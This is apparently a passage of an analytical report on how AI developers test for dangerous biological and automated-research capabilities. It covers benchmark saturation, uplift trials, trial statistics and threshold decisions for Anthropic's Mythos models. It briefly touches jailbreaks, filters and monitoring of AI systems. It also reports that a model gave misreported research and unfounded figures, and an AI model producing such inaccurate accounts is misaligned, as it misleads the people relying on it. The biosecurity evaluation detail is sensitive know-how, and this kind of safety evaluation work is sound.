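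The change is defensible, because CoBench is closer to Anthropic's real work and Anthropic published the 85% mark in August, before it released the Mythos 5.1 results. But Anthropic also wrote the test, chose the mark and holds all the data. Bova and colleagues suggest that evaluators register new tests in advance, along with the results they would expect if current estimates of danger were right and the results they would expect if those estimates were too low. Developers could also run both the old and new tests on at least one model, and let an outside body hold the shared questions. Outsiders could then tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a weaker model.

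Retiring a test can also change the standard by which models are judged. Once Anthropic drops its DNA-order screening test, none of the remaining automated CB-1 tests it reported for Mythos 5.1 will have decision headroom. This has little immediate effect because Anthropic already applies CB-1 protections, but a developer still deciding whether to apply them would lose its last automated test that could inform the decision.

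The outside reviewers of Anthropic's biological and chemical results for Mythos 5.1 complained that the company had renewed its tests too slowly. To their knowledge, it had added no automated test for CB-2, its threshold for replacing world-leading experts, since May 28. They named the RNA task as the latest addition. That task may predate May 28, because Anthropic later gave models reports of Mythos Preview's attempts at it, and Mythos Preview came out in April.

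Anthropic made some changes over the summer, including finer metrics for the RNA task, but added no new warning marks. Help Net Security's account of Mythos 5.2, released in November, mentions no new automated CB-2 test, though a short news report could easily leave one out. Other organisations did produce new tests that autumn. Scale AI released its private chemistry questions in October, and OpenAI's November results included private biology experiments and a simulated laboratory project.

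## What do uplift trials measure, and can they saturate too?

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, whereas most of the tests described so far score a model working alone.

### How a trial works

Researchers choose participants whose skill matches the actor they are worried about, such as undergraduates for CB-1, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all pick the model and do better because of their motivation. Participants work on a proxy task, since asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical. Graders assess the results without knowing which group produced them, because a grader who expects the model to help may mark its users generously.

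Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether participants used the model well or simply handed in its answer. Their main measure is

uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people with the model succeeded five times as often as those without it.

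The result of an uplift trial depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Usually that group has the internet but no AI, so the trial measures everything that AI adds. Researchers could instead allow older models and measure only what the new one adds. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 36% with this year's. The new model's uplift ratio is 3.6 compared with the internet alone, but 1.2 compared with last year's model.

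The second comparison makes sense if anyone can download the older model, because holding back the new one would not remove the help people already have. But it can hide a large change that comes in small steps. Six releases in a row with a ratio of 1.2 would nearly triple the success rate without any single trial looking alarming.

### Early and small trials

OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people in 2024. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy over using the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. They also cite an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, which found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model. Both results are outdated because the models are now obsolete.

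Anthropic ran trials to test whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped people plan the acquisition of biological weapons. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. Suppose three out of ten people succeed without a model and six out of ten succeed with one. The success rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in three.

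Some of Anthropic's more recent trials are just as small. In the June 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates planned with the model's help and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group. A trial of ten people can be convincing if the effect is large enough. If the model made no difference, all seven chemists who used it would beat all three who didn't only one time in 120. But Anthropic summarises the result in words, so readers can't tell whether the gap was that clear.

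In another exercise with Mythos 5, five teams developed scenarios for a biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no team that worked without the model, so the uplift is the participants' own estimate.

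### 153 novices in a laboratory

Righetti had called for a large laboratory trial of non-experts and later helped to lead one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use.

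The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the model group, who could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for this group, but four of its members still reported using AI occasionally. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together so the assessors couldn't tell which group had produced each one.

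The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Even without a model, novices reached about 5%, the rate Righetti had expected people to argue over.

The interval rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

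Other measures favoured the model group. It was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. On that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Chance would produce a gap that large in the model group's favour about 6% of the time. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to show it clearly.

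### 57 novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on biology tasks that people could do at a computer. Participants worked on eight sets of questions and problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47, who could program, did the longer tasks, each either with or without models.

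Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The headline result says models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and Chan and colleagues repeat that wording, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes common. For example, a rise from 25% to 75% triples the success rate but multiplies the odds by nine.

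Novices with models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. The novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The same ten people produced the results for six of the eight task sets, so their habits could have shaped much of the overall figure.

On one set of long virology tasks, models showed no benefit: people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that describes the key method, so the comparison group already had something a model might have helped them find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. Still, it shows how giving both groups too much help can hide uplift.

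### Why the two results differ

Experts wrote the questions for the computer tasks using the right technical terms, so a novice could paste one into a model without understanding it. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells looked unhealthy had to work out what to ask and judge whether the answer made sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason models that score well on benchmarks helped so little.

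The laboratory work also required skills that are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials. The model group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

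Part of the difference comes from the measure. The uplift ratio for growing cells was 1.25, compared with 3.4. Because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. The odds ratios, 1.8 and 4.2, are proportionally closer, though the effect in the laboratory is still smaller.

The laboratory result may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis, which argues that people overstate the barrier of hands-on skill. It found that newer models could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. But accurate guidance doesn't prove that a novice could follow it, and the laboratory trial measured whether novices could. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing results from such different studies, and recommend separate measurements of finding information,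 planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

Uplift also depends on what a person already knows. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A state laboratory may gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more there because it already has the staff and equipment to use it. A trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about either group.

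### Can a model replace a specialist?

Some participants in the laboratory trial may have done badly because they were not skilled at using models. Anthropic's exercises with Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, reduce this problem by pairing each biologist with an expert in using language models. They address a question closer to CB-2, which is whether a model lets generalists do the work of leading specialists. For Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

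With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capabilities. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good. Chance could also have hidden a real but moderate advantage for specialists.

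The Mythos 5.1 trial had two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and graders could not reliably tell their reports apart. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, although the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. With only five reports, however, the graders had little chance to show they could tell the difference, because someone guessing which two came from specialists would be right one time in ten.

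A bigger problem is that Anthropic describes no teams working without the model. Perhaps the task needed less specialist knowledge than its designers thought, and generalists would have done well anyway. Suppose specialists would score 6 out of 10 without the model and generalists 3, and both score 7 with it. The model would have added one point for specialists and four for generalists, but exercises like these would measure only the two scores of 7. Seven of the nine participants who worked with Mythos 5.1 said the task would have been impossible without it, but that is their opinion, and nobody tested it.

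In the November trial of Mythos 5.2, teams worked on two other scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. According to passages from the system card that Zvi quotes, a team of experts on those viruses wrote the highest-rated report, so specialist knowledge may still have helped. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

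Time saved has no fixed maximum, unlike a feasibility score, which can't go above 10. It could therefore still distinguish between models long after a success rate had reached 100%. If 16 hours count as two working days, doing 15 days of work in that time is a speed-up of 7.5. A later model might help a team do a year's work in the same two days, and the measured speed-up would be larger.

The measure is also much less precise than a success rate. Graders have to imagine how long the work would take, and METR's own estimates of this kind were sometimes far off. The estimate also depends on the task. For Mythos 5, graders' estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5, but that doesn't mean Mythos 5 saved more time than the newer Mythos 5.2, because the scenarios were different. A report can contain weeks of work and still describe a plan that would fail, so a developer who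 relied on time saved would need to check feasibility as well.

### How a trial runs out of room

An uplift trial can saturate in a way that no ordinary test does. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so

highest possible uplift ratio = 1 ÷ success rate of the comparison group

If 25% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed four. A developer who had chosen a ratio of five as its warning mark would never reach it, however capable the model became. The ceiling varied widely between the task sets in the computer-based study:

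| Task set | Without models | With models | Uplift ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Long virology tasks | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The first and third rows have similar ratios, but very different room for those ratios to rise. People with models had already reached more than three quarters of the maximum ratio on the DNA fragment task, but just over a quarter on the Virology Capabilities Test.

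Letting the comparison group use older models lowers the ceiling further, and the ceiling drops again each time the group gets a newer model. If people succeed 80% of the time with last year's model, the ratio for this year's model can't exceed 1.25.

Designers can raise the ceiling by choosing a harder task, but then they need more participants. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

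*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers need

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 people per group

That is about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as in the laboratory trial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. This would take about 715 people per group. The table shows the trade-off for a model that doubles the success rate, using 80% power:

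| Success rate without the model | Highest possible ratio | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 20 | About 430 |
| 10% | 10 | About 200 |
| 25% | 4 | About 55 |

A trial with a 1% base rate is far too large to run in a laboratory. Raising the base rate to 25% makes the trial feasible but leaves less room to measure uplift, so it soon saturates. Designers can reduce this trade-off by counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, because participants who get halfway then contribute information even if they don't finish.

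If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, which deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, it could also be luck. If ten people all fail without a model, their true success rate could be as high as 26%, in which case the true ratio would be at most about four.

Trials can also stop detecting improvements because participants don't make full use of the model. In the computer-based study, the best model working alone beat people with models on most of the tests that allowed the comparison. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49% and people with models scored 25%. If a better model scored 60% alone, people who ignored half of its good advice might not improve much. This is a strong reason to test the model alone as well.

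### Skill, delay and cost

A trial can understate or overstate how much a model helps, depending on how skilled the participants are at using models. People in the laboratory trial had four hours of training beforehand, much less practice than a determined attacker could get. Some participants in the computer-based study had already worked on evaluating models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. The models in that study kept their normal safeguards, but nearly 90% of the people using them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

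As more people learn to use AI well, an old model could provide more uplift than it did when researchers tested it. A trial result therefore applies to a particular model, group of people and time, and developers can't assume it will still hold for the same model two years later.

Trials are slow as well. The laboratory trial began on June 26, 2025, and its results appeared on February 18, 2026, almost eight months later. Anthropic would release about ten models in that time at the rate it published system cards in the summer of 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants received access to both. The result therefore describes a changing mixture of models, all now more than a year old.

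Anthropic's exercises with Frontier Design Group take 16 hours of the teams' time, so they fit a release schedule much better, but they are smaller and have no comparison group. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping trials saves effort, but several small improvements could accumulate between them.

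Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression to existing trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the forecast crosses a warning threshold. This would be quick and cheap, but few trials exist to fit the regression, and they differ in their tasks and participants. A forecast based on saturated benchmarks would also stop rising when the scores did, even if the models kept getting more useful to an attacker.

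Cost limits the size of laboratory trials. Each participant in the 2025 trial had up to 156 hours of paid sessions. A trial with 860 people would therefore need up to about 134,000 paid hours, or $2.7 million at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, plus the cost of staff, materials and laboratory space. A developer could afford this, but probably not for every model, and recruiting 860 novices who are free for eight weeks might be harder than funding the trial.

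Ethics limits how realistic a trial can be, because a proxy task closer to making a weapon teaches participants more about how to make one. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the steps separately rather than as one project. An ethics board approved the trial, and advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing it.

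Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a proxy by how well it predicts performance on similar harmless tasks. In their example, a proxy passes if it explains more than 25% of the variation in people's results on those tasks. A proxy could therefore pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, even on harmless tasks.

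## Should benchmarks or uplift trials decide whether a threshold is crossed?

A developer usually has only weeks to decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the evidence is nearly always incomplete. There are four main views on how to decide. The first is that developers should act on benchmark cutoffs they set in advance. The second is that they should run experiments on what people can do with the model, and the third is that experts should weigh all the evidence together. The fourth is that a developer who can't rule out danger should act as if the model had crossed the threshold and focus on testing safeguards.

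### Benchmark scores fixed in advance

A benchmark costs little to run, and testers can repeat it on every new model within days. A developer that publishes a threshold score before testing also can't easily explain away a result it dislikes.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for measurable triggers. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, a company states how much risk it will accept, then pairs each warning sign with a protection that must be in place once the sign appears. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets, such as keeping the success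 rate of jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) below 1%.

OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its AI self-improvement thresholds is crossed when a generational advance, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such numbers, outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. A published number also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard. But their study scored whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and it predates the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

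The main objection to relying on a benchmark is that a precise score can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a regulator had required CB-1 safeguards for any model that beat the typical expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have triggered that rule in February 2024. Yet much stronger models gave novices no clear advantage on the main measure of the 2025 laboratory trial. We can't determine from the benchmark score whether the rule would have imposed safeguards more than a year too early or the trial was too small to detect a real danger.

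### Experiments with people

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern how much a model helps people, which is what an uplift trial measures. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT want uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track how much their models help with attacks, but use incompatible methods.

They propose that regulators require a review whenever the uplift ratio passes a preset value. They also want researchers to register trials with a government institute before collecting data, and to stop treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety. A developer would instead choose the largest acceptable uplift in advance and show that the true effect is very likely below it.

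This would make trials much more useful for ruling out danger, but someone would still have to choose the limit. The models in the laboratory trial would have passed if the limit had been a fivefold increase in success, but failed if it had been a twofold increase.

The result also depends on the task and the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues list three of Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.3. If the threshold had been 2, the model would have crossed it in one of the three trials.

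Some thresholds don't suit a trial. CB-2 concerns replacing world-leading specialists, who are too few to recruit for a large experiment. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the progress of a whole company, and nobody can randomly assign companies to spend a year with or without AI.

### Expert judgement

Anthropic has relied more on overall judgement since February 2026. According to *Section 2*, its revised policy puts less emphasis on ruling individual capabilities in or out and more on assessing total risk. For Mythos 5.1, the company combined automated tests, expert red-teaming and an exercise comparing specialist and generalist teams. For the first time, it also asked its science fellows to plan a novel attack. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

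The argument for this approach is that no single test covers a threshold as broad as CB-2. Anthropic points out that each automated test measures a particular skill, so together they may miss general improvements that make all biological research more productive. They can also miss weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 matched top specialists at designing RNA sequences, but people who worked with it on open-ended problems found that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

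However, outsiders can't easily tell careful judgement from wishful thinking. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

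Experts also disagree with each other. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological dangers, in which specialists differed widely on how much AI adds to biological risk. The choice of experts could therefore decide the outcome.

Comparing each model with the previous one is also a problem, because if every release is only modestly better than the last, a developer never has to account for the total change since its original safety argument. Zvi thinks Anthropic's method usually produces good decisions, but doubts it would give advance warning when a model overcomes the weaknesses that have kept its predecessors below CB-2.

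### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic takes the same approach to CB-1, and its protections for Mythos 5.1 include:

- filters that check conversations as they happen, and controls on who can get an exemption
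- rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a plan for fixing them quickly
- monitoring for attackers
- security against theft of the model's weights

Anthropic says that when these protections are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is an advantage because testers can try to get past a model's filters every day, while nobody can safely test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

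Legitimate users bear some of the burden. Anthropic accepts that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, block some harmless requests. The approach also replaces one hard question with another, which is how good the safeguards have to be. Anthropic describes the remaining risk from CB-1 as low but not negligible, without giving a number.

Developers also need to keep measuring a model's abilities after they turn the safeguards on. Suppose filters stop 99% of attackers, and a later model gives the remaining 1% ten times as much help. The filters would still stop 99%, but the attackers who get past them could do ten times as much damage.

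This approach also needs a safeguard less drastic than stopping. Filters on users' requests do little about automated AI research, because the company itself is the user.

### The decision on novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 decisions show how much can depend on expert judgement. The company decided that neither Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, nor Mythos 5.2, in November, could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. For Mythos 5.1, its reasons included the misreported research and unfounded figures that reviewers had found in the model's answers. It also named broader weaknesses:

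- The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely had original ideas.
- It showed poor strategic judgement. It built on whatever approach the user suggested, so a weak question got a weak answer, and it missed how errors add up over a long project.
- It made plans that ignored limits such as the available staff and laboratory space.

Better prompting helped with some of these problems, but the lack of ideas remained. Mythos 5.2 had similar faults. Anthropic, quoted by Zvi, says the model cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing research.

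Benchmark scores would have been ambiguous, because Mythos 5.1 passed all of Anthropic's automated CB-2 marks except the higher one on the RNA task. The model would have crossed the threshold if only the lower marks had been binding, but not if Anthropic had also required the higher one.

Trials couldn't settle the question either, because Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model. In the November exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. That suggests the model saved a lot of time, but it doesn't show that it replaced a leading specialist.

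Anthropic did not apply the CB-2 label to Mythos 5.1, but as a precaution it restricted access to the model's help with sensitive biology research more tightly than it had for Opus 5. Developers can make safeguards stricter as they become less confident that a model is below a threshold, without first concluding that the model has crossed it.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to the small number of experts and the lack of an independent assessment. They thought an independent assessment was needed because Anthropic had relied on subjective ratings and admitted to reduced confidence in its conclusions. They warned that an evaluation of this depth would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

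The complaint about the number of experts is strong. If ten experts rate a model and none gives it the top uplift rating, up to 26% of similar experts might still do so (the 95% upper limit). Anthropic would need 59 experts, all withholding the top rating, to lower that limit to 5%. But more experts would not fix a problem that affects all their ratings, such as testing a version of the model with worse weaknesses than the released one.

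Before its next test, Anthropic could answer Zvi's question about what higher score would have changed the CB-2 decision. For example, it could promise to treat CB-2 as crossed if generalists with the model matched specialists without it in two different scenarios, and graders gave at least half of the generalists' plans 6 out of 10 or more for feasibility. People could argue about those numbers, but they would know how far the current best score of 3 falls short. Experts would still do the grading, but the company would have less freedom to decide afterwards what the grades meant.

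### The decision on automated research

Anthropic has a quantitative threshold for automated AI research, which a model can reach by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it probably could not fully automate this work, but was not certain.

A dramatic acceleration in progress can also meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. To qualify, Anthropic must make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline pace. It compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The threshold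 applies if Anthropic observes or expects all of this.

By November 2026, several estimates were very close to two:

| Who made the estimate, and what it measures | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, progress up to July 15 | Less than 2 | Not public |
| METR, recalculated from Anthropic's private July figures | 1.97 | None given |
| METR, benchmark trend since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
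| METR, overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic, trend reported with Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

On November 9, Anthropic said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, although this assessment was uncertain. The next day, an amended prospectus for its planned share sale said the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because only the first is about a single model.

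Zvi strongly disputed the earlier statement. He is right that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling, because 32 of the 100 fits it ran on the trend gave a result of 2 or higher. But the central estimate was below 2, so a company that required positive evidence of a doubling could say it hadn't observed one. The rule didn't specify what to do when the evidence fell on both sides of its numerical threshold.

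The result was also very close to the threshold. If the baseline is the 13.6 index points a year that Anthropic gave earlier, a 1.88-fold acceleration means 25.6 points a year, and a doubling means 27.2. The gap is 1.6 points a year, while the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1's index score alone spans almost 11 points.

Reasonable changes to the method could move the estimate across the line:

- **The baseline.** If AI had already made progress 10% faster during the baseline period, the acceleration compared with research without AI would be 2.07.
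- **The share due to AI.** If the company counted only the 80% or so of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone added a full extra year of progress.
- **The models included.** Zvi reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included newer internal models that Anthropic had not released.

Of these, the share due to AI should matter least under the policy as Zinner describes it, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. But in September, Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI, which sounds like a stricter test. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR ruled out extra computing power. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration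 but would not explain why it has lasted.

Staff estimates were much higher than these figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be consistent with a doubling of progress. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast. But people may misjudge their own productivity, and METR found the answers hard to interpret. A company that relied on such a survey alone could badly overestimate its progress.

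A developer that bases the decision on expected progress can act sooner, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration in time. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public report and didn't state in the prospectus how much acceleration it expects or when.

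Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

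This debate was better than the one about CB-2 because it involved a number, even though the number was disputed. Critics could calculate how close Anthropic was to the threshold and identify the assumptions that mattered. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, could compare Anthropic's report with its policy and conclude that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Nobody can do the same for CB-2, because Anthropic hasn't said what result would count as crossing it.

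### How well do benchmark scores predict uplift?

The little evidence available suggests that benchmark scores are better at ranking models than at measuring how much they help people. If scores reliably predicted the amount of help, developers would rarely need a trial. In one set of Anthropic results that Vaccaro and colleagues list, stronger models helped more, as their general abilities would suggest, with the uplift ratio rising from 1.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.8 for Opus 4 and 2.0 for Opus 4.5. But models that roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks made little measurable difference in the laboratory.

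A developer could therefore use a benchmark to decide when to re-examine a model, but not to determine whether it had crossed the threshold. More trials would help, especially if researchers repeated the same task with several generations of models. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine numerical ratios, drawn from five publications and based on different tasks, which is far too little data to fit a reliable formula that includes several benchmarks.

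### Can trials keep up with new models?

Speed matters less when a trial finds danger than when it doesn't. If last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's stronger model probably will too, so even after the company replaces the model, the trial is still evidence that a threshold has been crossed. A reassuring result goes out of date much sooner because the new model may have a skill the old one lacked. Developers therefore can't keep using old trials to show that new models are safe.

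### Who pays for a mistake?

A developer can make two kinds of mistake. It can restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to restrict a dangerous one (a miss). If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, then treating it as crossed has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. For automated research, if we treat the 32 results out of 100 as a rough 32% chance that progress had doubled, waiting makes sense only if a miss is less than about 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is hard to defend when the response is closer monitoring and better security. Stopping development would make a false alarm much more harmful, so waiting would be easier to defend.

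A false alarm loses the developer sales and time, while most of the harm from a missed threshold crossing would fall on other people. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. This is a good reason to give outsiders a say in the decision, whether it relies on benchmarks or uplift trials.

The same trade-off affects trial design. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But with a 5% false-alarm rate, 95% power only makes the two errors equally likely. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% at the same power would make misses the rarer error and reduce the number of participants needed by about 17%.

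### Should a number be binding?

Anthropic's earlier policy came close to a binding rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, if a model reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The February revision replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive argued that a single company's commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

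Anthropic also had evidence that thresholds hadn't worked as it hoped. Zvi's two-part *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports the company's conclusion that its earlier policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous models were, especially in biology. A binding rule is hard to sustain if people can't agree whether its conditions have been met. But Zvi objects that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

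The law may also discourage companies from committing to precise numbers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act at a score of 80% takes on much more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Regulators could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to include measurable triggers.

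Crossing a numerical threshold can also trigger binding measures without forcing a company to stop. In Anthropic's policy, the plans for the automated-research threshold include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, doing ambitious security research, and systematically checking whether its models behave as intended. The company recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. When the consequences are this limited, a false alarm does fairly little harm, so the case for letting a number trigger them automatically is stronger.

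### Using a benchmark to trigger a trial

Staged designs use cheap tests to decide when expensive ones are worth running. Google DeepMind's framework works partly this way. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned to test its cyber abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards.

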